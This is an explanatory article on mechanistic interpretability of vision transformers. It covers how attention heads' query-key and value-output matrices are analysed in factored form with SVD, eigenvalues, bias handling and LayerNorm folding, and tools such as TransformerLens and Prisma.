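# Factored-matrix decomposition of component interactions in vision transformers

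## Vision transformers as sums of component outputs

Factored-matrix decomposition is a family of methods for working out how the parts of a vision transformer influence one another. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors through a stack of layers until they can be used to classify the image or match it to a caption. The parts that update the vectors exchange information only through a shared running total, which each part reads from and adds to. They do both through weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. Researchers can therefore multiply one part's matrices by another's and break the product into simple pieces.

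The approach comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which writes a transformer language model as a sum of separate contributions. Most of the algebra also holds for vision transformers.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), keeping the language transformer as unchanged as possible. The running example here is ViT-B/16, the paper's Base model with 16-pixel patches, which has 86 million parameters.

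The model cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of width 768. The two sizes match by coincidence, and the Large model maps the same 768 numbers to a width of 1024. The model also places an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the CLS (short for "class") token, which starts out identical for every image.

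That gives 197 tokens. The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector for its place in the sequence, because attention by itself does not depend on where a patch is. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that these embeddings come to reflect the two-dimensional grid of patches during training, although the grid is not built into them. Patches that are close together, or in the same row or column, end up with similar position embeddings.

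Twelve layers follow, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the CLS token's vector represents the whole image. In the fine-tuned classifier, a single linear layer turns that vector into one score, or logit, for each class.

### Inside a head and an MLP

Before a token's vector enters the heads or the MLP of a layer, it passes through LayerNorm, a rescaling that Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to shorten training. For a vector $x$ with $d = 768$ entries, it computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of those entries and returns

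$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as an example. Only the division by the vector's standard deviation varies across tokens and images. The rest is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.

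Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the normalised vector of token $i$, as a row. An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a vector from 768 numbers to 64, the width of the head. They produce a query, a key and a value for each token:

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

The attention score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, divided by the square root of the head width:

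$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{64}}$$

A function called softmax then turns the 197 scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

When $A_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ "attends" to token $j$. The head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the result from 64 numbers back to 768:

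$$a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

A head does two separable jobs: the queries and keys determine which tokens it draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them and in what form it passes that information on. Elhage and colleagues stressed that a head therefore becomes a linear function of its (normalised) inputs if one records the attention weights from a run of the model and holds them fixed.

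No single matrix can replace an MLP layer, because the layer applies a nonlinear function, GELU, between two matrix multiplications. The first matrix maps $\hat{x}_i$ to 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The second matrix then maps the results back to 768 numbers.

### The residual stream

The output of a head or MLP does not replace the token's vector. The model adds it on. LayerNorm acts only on the copy that a layer receives, so the vector that travels from layer to layer remains a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. For token $i$ at the end of ViT-B/16 it reads

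$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the starting vector (patch plus position, or CLS plus position), $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. That makes 144 heads, 12 MLPs and a starting vector, or 157 terms, apart from a few constant bias vectors.

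An attention layer's output is a sum over heads, though textbooks write it as a single matrix product. In that form, the 12 head results are joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix, which is faster to compute. Splitting the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 rows gives each head its own $W_O$, and adding the heads' separate products gives exactly the same output.

Why does the sum matter? Take a head in layer 3 and another in layer 7. The later head never receives the earlier one's output as such; it receives the total, which contains that output as one term. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding. Leaving LayerNorm's rescaling aside, the earlier head's share of the later head's query is therefore

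$$a_i^{(3)} W_Q^{(7)} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{(3)}\, \hat{x}_j\, W_V^{(3)} W_O^{(3)} W_Q^{(7)}$$

The three matrices at the end do not depend on the image. The product $W_O^{(3)} W_Q^{(7)}$ is only a 64 by 64 matrix, and it describes the whole direct channel from one head's output to the other's query. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act like weights between two layers that the architecture does not connect directly. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_K$, $W_V$ or the first matrix of an MLP gives the other channels.

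The virtual weights show only what could pass between two components, and finding out what does pass requires running the model on an image. LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on every term in the residual stream, so a change in one term slightly rescales all the others. Terms can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may serve to erase what earlier layers added. They developed their framework on language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, each with an MLP.

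The outputs of all 36,864 neurons in ViT-B/16's 12 layers share a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. There is also little reason to expect any one of the 768 coordinates to mean something by itself. LayerNorm aside, rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The coordinate axes therefore don't show which directions in the space matter.

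### Rank and singular value decomposition

One place to look for directions is the weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. When a 768 × 64 matrix is multiplied by a 64 × 768 matrix, as in $W_V W_O$, the product has nearly 590,000 entries but a rank of at most 64, because the first matrix reduces each input to 64 numbers.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of the simplest possible matrices, those of rank one:

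$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ are orthonormal, and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. There are $r$ of them, where $r$ is the rank (University of Illinois, *Singular Value Decompositions*). Each triple $(u_k, \sigma_k, v_k)$ is a singular mode.

*Singular Value Decomposition*, a teaching note from TU Berlin, describes a rank-one matrix as reading a single input direction, scaling it, and writing the result along a single output direction. With token vectors as rows, mode $k$ takes the dot product of the vector with $u_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and outputs that multiple of $v_k$. Keeping only the first $r$ modes gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to the full matrix in total squared error.

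Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so neither vector's sign is meaningful alone. When two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not uniquely determined, since applying the same rotation to the two $u$ vectors and the two $v$ vectors gives an equally valid decomposition. Every matrix has an SVD, even one filled with random numbers, so the fact that a head's matrix splits into 64 modes is not evidence that the network computes in those 64 pieces.

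### Classifiers, DINOv2 and CLIP

The same architecture can learn from different training signals. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on labelled images, using datasets that ranged from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, to a private Google set of 303 million images. They applied the classification loss only to the CLS token.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on 142 million images without labels or text. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's own past weights. The student must match the teacher's CLS output on a different crop of the same image, and also its output for patches hidden from the student, so the patch tokens get a training signal of their own. The successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), scales this up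 to 7 billion parameters and then distils the result into smaller models. It also replaces the added position embeddings with rotary ones, which act on queries and keys inside each head, so the residual stream's starting vector contains no position information.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. A linear projection maps each encoder's final vector into a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for true pairs in a batch and lowers it for all mismatched ones. CLIP can then classify an image with no further training (zero-shot classification) by encoding each class name as text and picking the class whose vector is closest to the image's. This matched the ImageNet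 accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. Siméoni and colleagues report that later models in the CLIP line, such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were trained on more than 40 billion pairs.

### Where images differ from text

Because a language model has a vocabulary, Elhage and colleagues could multiply a head's matrices by the embeddings of some 50,000 tokens and get a huge but readable table of which token promotes which. Patches don't come from a list like this, and with 256 levels per colour value there are $256^{768}$ possible ones. To find out what a direction responds to, a researcher has to collect images and look at them, and the answer can still be ambiguous. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* gives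 the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

GPT-style language models also use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. An ordinary ViT has no mask, so all 197 tokens can attend to each other in every layer. Layers still run in order, but attention within a layer doesn't follow token order, and Joseph warns that some techniques from language break as a result. For example, induction heads in text look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next, but it isn't obvious what "next" would mean in an image.

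The last difference is in the output. A language model ends in a matrix that converts a vector into scores for words, and researchers can also apply this matrix to vectors from the middle of the network. A ViT classifier scores only a fixed list of classes. Joseph fed the final patch vectors of one through its 1,000-class ImageNet layer and got a rough map of the scene, with cat patches labelled as cat and toilet patches as toilet, though the middle of a green apple was labelled as a bagel. CLIP allows comparison with any phrase because its images and text share a space. DINOv2 has neither a class list nor a space shared with text. Its training objective compares scores for learned "prototypes" that have no names.

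## The factored matrix of an attention head

The four weight matrices of a head work in pairs. Putting the formulas for the query and the key into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, \hat{x}_j^\top}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The queries and keys have disappeared. A single 768 × 768 matrix, $W_Q W_K^\top$, now stands between the two token vectors. This is the query-key matrix. The head's output simplifies in the same way:

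$$a_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, \hat{x}_j\Big)\, W_V W_O$$

The head takes the attention-weighted average of the token vectors and multiplies it by the value-output matrix $W_V W_O$. Both formulas leave out the biases for now.

The query-key and value-output matrices have the same shape, but the first takes two token vectors and returns a number, while the second takes one vector and returns another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), a study of language models, treats this as a difference of type and analyses the two matrices with different tools.

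A toy head shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the head has a width of two, with

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q W_K^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product correspond to queries and the columns to keys. A query token on axis 1 scores 6 with a key token on axis 2, a query token on axis 2 scores 1 with a key token on axis 1, and every other pair of axes scores 0. If an image has one token on each axis, then after the scores are divided by $\sqrt{2}$ and passed through softmax, the token on axis 1 gives 97% of its attention to the token on axis 2. The token on axis 2 gives about 50% to the token on axis 1 and splits the rest evenly. The query-key matrix need not be symmetric, so two tokens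 can attend to each other by different amounts.

### Why only the products have meaning

Many different pairs of factors give the same product. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $P$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q P$, and replace $W_K$ with $W_K P^{-\top}$ (the transpose of the inverse). Then

$$(W_Q P)(W_K P^{-\top})^\top = W_Q P P^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that every score, and therefore every attention weight, stays the same. The same method works on the other pair, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which become $W_V P$ and $P^{-1} W_O$.

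In the toy head, let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with entries ½ and 5. The nonzero entries of $W_Q$ change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 5, and those of $W_K$ change from 3 and 1 to 6 and 0.2. The head computes the same scores as before, but someone looking at $W_Q$ would conclude that the head's queries respond most to axis 1 before the change and to axis 2 after it.

If both factors have full rank, two pairs of factors with the same product can differ only by an invertible matrix $P$ of this kind. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) uses this fact to describe all the parameter settings that give the same attention function. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts the redundant parameters. The matrix $P$ has 64² = 4,096 entries, so the 98,304 numbers in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ provide only 94,208 degrees of freedom that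 affect the scores. The redundant share is one divided by twice the number of heads, or about 4% in ViT-B. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), rotary position embeddings remove most of the freedom to choose $P$ in the query-key pair, leaving one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates that they rotate together.

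The loss of capacity is only four percent, but it rules out a good deal of analysis. The 64 coordinates of a query or a value are arbitrary, so there is no point in asking what "coordinate 17 of the query" responds to. Elhage and colleagues say that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. The size of a single factor is also arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, multiplying $W_Q$ by a positive number and dividing $W_K$ by the same number. The function stays the same, but the gradients of the two factors scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change.

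A single factor does determine the subspace it reads from. The columns of $W_Q$ and $W_Q P$ span the same 64-dimensional space, and no query in that head can depend on anything outside it. Even this subspace can mislead because, as Wang points out, $W_K$ may strongly read a direction that the query side never matches. That direction gets a singular value near zero in the product, but an analysis of $W_K$ alone would count it in full.

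Which pair of factors a trained model ends up with depends partly on the optimiser. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare and tracked the difference $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$, which ideal gradient descent leaves constant. The difference stayed constant under plain stochastic gradient descent but drifted under AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Some heads shifted weight towards the queries and others towards the keys, most strongly in the earliest layer. Morrow then reset the factors every 200 steps to a balanced pair with the same product, and the overall loss did not change.

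### Storing and decomposing the product

The full query-key matrix of one ViT-B head has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. Its two factors contain the same information in 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 numbers, a sixth as many. The model's 144 heads have 288 such matrices, two per head. Together these have about 170 million entries, roughly twice the model's parameter count, while their factors have 28 million.

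Elhage and colleagues therefore advise keeping such matrices in factored form and splitting any longer chain of matrices at its narrowest point. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of transformers, does this with a class named FactoredMatrix. Each object stores a left factor $A$ and a right factor $B$, and represents the product $AB$. The factors are $A = W_Q$ and $B = W_K^\top$ for the query-key matrix, and $A = W_V$ and $B = W_O$ for the value-output matrix. One object can hold the factors for multiple heads, indexed by layer and head number.

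Its most important method computes the SVD of $AB$ without forming $AB$. The source code, printed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), takes four steps:

1. Decompose each thin factor separately: $A = U_A S_A V_A^\top$ and $B = U_B S_B V_B^\top$. Each decomposition has at most 64 modes.
2. Multiply the inner parts to get a small 64 × 64 matrix, $C = S_A V_A^\top U_B S_B$.
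3. Decompose the small matrix: $C = U_C S_C V_C^\top$.
4. Recombine: $U = U_A U_C$, $S = S_C$ and $V = V_B V_C$.

Substituting each step into the next shows why this works:

$$AB = U_A \,(S_A V_A^\top U_B S_B)\, V_B^\top = (U_A U_C)\, S_C\, (V_B V_C)^\top$$

The outer matrices on the right-hand side have orthonormal columns, as an SVD requires, because $U_A$ has orthonormal columns and $U_C$ only rotates or reflects them within the space they span. The same is true of $V_B$ and $V_C$. The result is exact apart from rounding.

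In the toy head, $W_Q$ has singular values 2 and 1, and $W_K^\top$ has 3 and 1. The small matrix in step 2 comes out diagonal, with entries 6 and 1, so step 3 has nothing left to do. The product has two singular modes:

$$W_Q W_K^\top = 6\, e_1 e_2^\top + 1\, e_2 e_1^\top$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unit vectors along the first two axes. The first mode pairs a query on axis 1 with a key on axis 2, and the second does the reverse. The singular values are the two scores found earlier. With a less tidy pair of factors, the separate singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would not simply multiply, and step 3 would have real work to do.

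The saving is large because the work in an SVD grows roughly with the longer side times the square of the shorter one. By that count, two 768 × 64 decompositions and one 64 × 64 decomposition take about a seventieth of the work of a single 768 × 768 decomposition. The full decomposition would also return 704 extra modes whose singular values are zero up to rounding error and whose vectors contain no information about the head.

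The class calls its third output `Vh`, a name that usually means the transposed matrix $V^\top$. The code returns $V$ itself, so the right singular vectors are the columns of `Vh`.

The product of two factored matrices is also factored. For the chain $W_V^{(3)} W_O^{(3)} W_Q^{(7)} W_K^{(7)\top}$, which links a head in layer 3 to the query side of a head in layer 7, the class first computes the 64 × 64 matrix $W_O^{(3)} W_Q^{(7)}$. It then multiplies $W_V^{(3)}$ by this matrix to get the left factor and keeps $W_K^{(7)\top}$ as the right factor, so it never builds a 768 × 768 matrix.

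The SVD also provides a standard choice among the infinitely many equivalent pairs of factors. `make_even` returns $U\sqrt{S}$ and $\sqrt{S}\,V^\top$, which splits the singular values equally between the two factors. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes an experimental option, off by default, that rewrites a model's weights using the SVD. It balances $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but puts all the singular values of $W_V W_O$ into $W_V$. $W_O$ then preserves norms, so the 64-dimensional vector inside the head has the same norm as the 768-dimensional vector the head writes. The model behaves as before, and its internal vectors at least have a defined scale.

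### Eigenvalues and singular values

A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a square matrix $M$ if some nonzero row vector $x$ satisfies $xM = \lambda x$, which means that the matrix returns the vector multiplied by $\lambda$. Factored form gives a shortcut here too. Suppose $y$ is an eigenvector of the small reversed product $BA$, so that $yBA = \lambda y$. Then

$$(yB)\,AB = (yBA)\,B = \lambda\,(yB)$$

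so $yB$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with the same eigenvalue, provided $\lambda$ is not zero. The argument also runs in the other direction, so $AB$ and $BA$ share all their nonzero eigenvalues. FactoredMatrix therefore finds the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix, and the 704 missing ones are zero.

For the toy head,

$$BA = W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2 = 6$. They are $\pm\sqrt{6}$, or about ±2.45. The singular values are 6 and 1. Which numbers should a researcher use?

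Singular values suit the query-key matrix better than eigenvalues. The eigenvalue equation compares an input vector with an output vector, but a query-key matrix takes a query and a key and outputs only a score. The toy head's eigenvalues, ±2.45, match neither of its scores, and their eigenvectors mix the two axes that are separate in the scores. If the head's second mode were missing, so that only the 6 remained, all the eigenvalues would be zero even though the head still had a strong preference. Wang therefore uses SVD for query-key matrices.

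The value-output matrix reads from the residual stream and writes back into it, so its inputs and outputs can be compared directly. An eigenvector with a positive real eigenvalue is a direction that the head copies from one token to another. If the eigenvalue is negative, the head writes the direction with its sign reversed, which can erase existing information when the head attends mainly to the token it is writing to. To test for copying in text models, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the value-output matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices and looked for positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones.

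The test has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still reverse some inputs. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet an input on axis 1 comes out with −1 on axis 1. Positive eigenvalues mean that a matrix copies on average.

Singular values answer a different question about the value-output matrix: which directions the head reads most strongly, and where it writes them. A head that turns one direction into an unrelated one can have large singular values and no positive eigenvalues at all. Neither set of numbers replaces the other. For an overall measure of strength, though, singular values are the ones to use. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of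 its squared singular values, and FactoredMatrix computes it that way:

$$\|AB\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

For the toy head this gives $\sqrt{36 + 1} = \sqrt{37}$, or about 6.1.

It is tempting to reuse the eigenvalue shortcut here and take the norm of $BA$. That gives $\sqrt{9 + 4} = \sqrt{13}$, about 3.6, which is wrong, because swapping the factors preserves eigenvalues but not singular values. Elhage and colleagues made this very mistake in the library behind their 2021 paper and later published a correction. It affected one diagram, of how strongly the heads of a two-layer model feed each other, and the corrected version showed more interaction than the original. A safe shortcut does exist. Wang multiplies two small matrices of dot products and adds up the diagonal, which in row notation is

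$$\|W_Q W_K^\top\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big(W_Q^\top W_Q \; W_K^\top W_K\big)$$

In the toy head, the two small matrices are diagonal, with entries 4 and 1 for the queries and 9 and 1 for the keys. Multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the products gives 4 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 37, as expected.

### Biases and softmax

In most implementations, a head also adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to every query, key and value. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ as rows, the score before division by 8 expands into four terms, which Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write out in the same notation:

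$$(\hat{x}_i W_Q + b_Q)(\hat{x}_j W_K + b_K)^\top = \underbrace{\hat{x}_i W_Q W_K^\top \hat{x}_j^\top}_{\text{query and key}} + \underbrace{\hat{x}_i W_Q b_K^\top}_{\text{query only}} + \underbrace{b_Q W_K^\top \hat{x}_j^\top}_{\text{key only}} + \underbrace{b_Q b_K^\top}_{\text{constant}}$$

The second and fourth terms don't depend on $j$, so for a given query they add the same amount to all 197 scores. Call that amount $c_i$, write $t_{ij}$ for the first term, and write $g_j$ for the third. Softmax then gives

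$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{(t_{ij} + g_j + c_i)/8}}{\sum_m e^{(t_{im} + g_m + c_i)/8}} = \frac{e^{t_{ij}/8}\, e^{g_j/8}}{\sum_m e^{t_{im}/8}\, e^{g_m/8}}$$

The factor $e^{c_i/8}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The key bias occurs only in this factor, so it has no effect on attention.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* by replacing biases in trained language models with random numbers between −5 and 5. In RoBERTa-large models, accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44% when they replaced the key biases, but fell to 70.07% when they replaced the query biases and 49.08% when they replaced the value biases. The derivation does not depend on the tokens being words, so it also applies to image patches.

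The key-only term remains, and it multiplies each token's weight by $e^{g_j/8}$ before normalisation, whatever the query. If $g_j$ is about 5.5 higher for one patch than for another, the term doubles the ratio of the first patch's weight to the second's for every query in the image. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) deliberately adds a separate learned term of this kind to each head and describes it as a positive gate on each token.

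If the toy head has a query bias of (1, 0), the key-only term adds 3 to the score of a key on axis 2. Without the bias, a query on axis 3 scores 0 with every key and spreads its attention evenly over the three tokens. The bias raises the share of the token on axis 2 to 81%, although the query-key matrix contains no match between the two axes. An attention map that highlights the same patch for every query may therefore reflect this term, which the singular modes of $W_Q W_K^\top$ alone don't capture.

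One remedy is to build the biases into the matrix. Ahmad and colleagues put a 1 in front of every token vector and add the bias as an extra row on top of each factor:

$$\begin{pmatrix} b_Q \\ W_Q \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} b_K \\ W_K \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}$$

The result is a 769 × 769 matrix for ViT-B, still of rank 64 at most, that contains all four terms. Two of these terms change the SVD even though they have no effect on attention. If the toy head has no query bias and a key bias of (5, 0), for example, the largest singular value of the enlarged matrix rises from 6 to $\sqrt{136}$, about 11.7, and its key-side vector points mostly along the constant coordinate. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition removes both terms without changing the attention weights.

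The cancellation also limits comparisons between queries. Softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so a score of 6 for one query and 4 for another doesn't mean that the first attends more sharply.

A head's value bias adds the same constant, $b_V W_O$, to every token of every image, because each query's attention weights sum to one. The weight-processing code in TransformerLens adds up these constants over all the heads in a layer and moves the total into the layer's output bias, so that the constants don't count toward any individual head's contribution.

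### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

The formulas so far use $\hat{x}_i$, the vector after LayerNorm. The model's components write to $x_i$, the vector in the residual stream, so a researcher has to express the head in terms of $x_i$ to connect its matrices with those components.

Apart from the added shift $\beta$, the fixed steps of LayerNorm are matrix multiplications. Subtracting the mean multiplies the vector by $C = I - \frac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and applying the scale $\gamma$ multiplies it by a matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. With $\sigma_i$ for the token's standard deviation, and leaving out the tiny constant $\epsilon$,

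$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, x_i\, C\, \text{diag}(\gamma) + \beta$$

The query then becomes

$$\hat{x}_i W_Q + b_Q = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, x_i \tilde{W}_Q + \tilde{b}_Q, \qquad \tilde{W}_Q = C\, \text{diag}(\gamma)\, W_Q, \qquad \tilde{b}_Q = \beta W_Q + b_Q$$

Folding replaces $W_Q$ and $b_Q$ with $\tilde{W}_Q$ and $\tilde{b}_Q$, and does the same for $W_K$ and $W_V$. $W_O$ needs no folding on its input side because there is no LayerNorm between $W_V$ and $W_O$. The folded matrices are still 768 × 64, so everything above about factored form still applies.

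Folding in the scale $\gamma$ stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, so $\tilde{W}_Q \tilde{W}_K^\top$ generally has different singular vectors from $W_Q W_K^\top$. The singular vectors of the folded matrix are directions in the residual stream, so unlike those of the original matrix, they can be compared directly with the output of earlier components. Folding in the shift $\beta$ gives a head without a query bias the bias $\beta W_Q$. This adds a term to the attention scores that depends only on the key and therefore favours the same tokens for every query.

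The division by $\sigma_i$, which varies with the token and the image, cannot go into the weights. With $c_i$ again standing for the terms that cancel, the full score is

$$8\, s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \tilde{W}_Q \tilde{W}_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} + \frac{\tilde{b}_Q \tilde{W}_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sigma_j} + c_i$$

Since $\sigma_i$ is the same for all keys, it affects how far apart the first term's values are but not their order. The key's own $\sigma_j$ can change the order. Suppose a query with $\sigma_i = 1$ has raw products of 16 and 24 with two patches whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. After division the products are 16 and 12, so the first patch now ranks higher. A calculation from residual-stream vectors that skips the division by $\sigma_j$ will overrate patches whose entries vary widely.

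For a single image, the usual solution is to record each standard deviation during a run and hold it fixed, much as one freezes the attention weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does this in its derivation, which makes LayerNorm a linear map plus a constant. The frozen version can't be used to predict what would happen if a component's output changed, since that would also change $\sigma_i$. An analysis from weights alone has no run in which to record these values. Wang notes that the missing values matter less when comparing the inputs to one component at one position, since they all share the same divisor, than when multiplying strengths along a path through several layers, where each step introduces a new one.

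Published singular vectors may come from weights with or without LayerNorm folded in, and software defaults have changed. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) records that TransformerLens 2.16.1 folded LayerNorm by default when loading a language model. Version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

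## Software for extracting and analysing the matrices

The weight file downloaded with a trained model contains each attention head's four matrices, so the algebra needs no special software. Libraries help by standardising the names and layouts of weights, which differ between model collections, and by saving the token vectors computed inside the model, which ordinary code discards after use. Researchers need these vectors to study how a matrix acts on an image.

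### Prisma and its toy models

Prisma is an open-source toolkit for this kind of work on vision models. Sonia Joseph created it, and the ViT Prisma README describes it as largely based on TransformerLens. Its central class, HookedViT, loads a vision transformer and places hooks throughout it, which are named points where the user can attach functions that read or change the vectors passing through. According to *Prisma* (2025), this interface works with more than 75 image and video models from timm (a large collection of image models), OpenCLIP (open versions of CLIP) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing models).

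The hooks let a single run cache every internal vector. The user can then split a class score into direct contributions, or feed patch vectors from a middle layer into the final classifier, a technique called the logit lens. Activation patching uses the same hooks. One demo notebook changes a small part of a model's internal state and turns its prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The toolkit also connects to ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, and can train sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which re-express a model's internal vectors and MLP layers, respectively, using many rarely active features.

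Neither the paper nor the README mentions a factored-matrix class or functions for composition scores, which estimate from weights alone how strongly one component's output matrix feeds a later component's input matrix. The code may still contain them, and searching the installed package will show whether it does. Either way, the FactoredMatrix class in TransformerLens accepts any two matrices of matching shape, including ones loaded with Prisma.

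Prisma also comes with small vision transformers of one to four layers, most of them in two versions, with and without MLPs. The README gives their accuracy on ImageNet and on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes in which the task is to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart:

| Layers | ImageNet, with MLPs | ImageNet, attention only | dSprites, with MLPs | dSprites, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
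| 1 | 16% | 11% | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 99.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 100% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 100% | 99.1% |

The attention-only models suit factored matrices best because, once the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors are fixed, every path from a patch to a class score is a product of value-output matrices, with no nonlinear layer in between. On ImageNet these models are poor classifiers, and the fourth layer does not raise the rounded score. The four-layer dSprites model is more useful because it nearly solves its task, so explaining its weights would show how a working model does that task.

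Another toy model, with three layers, uses patches of 32 pixels instead of 16. It has 50 tokens, so each attention map has 2,500 entries rather than 38,809, which is few enough for Prisma's interactive viewer to draw in a browser. Prisma's developers also released checkpoints from the training runs, so a researcher could follow how a head's singular modes form.

### TransformerLens, NNsight and Spectra

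TransformerLens began as a library for GPT-2-style language models. Up to version 2, its developers had to rewrite each architecture in their own code before anyone could load it. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps the original Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter that records where the attention layers, MLPs and other parts are. That release covered 48 architectures, including LLaVA, which passes patch vectors from a CLIP encoder to a language model.

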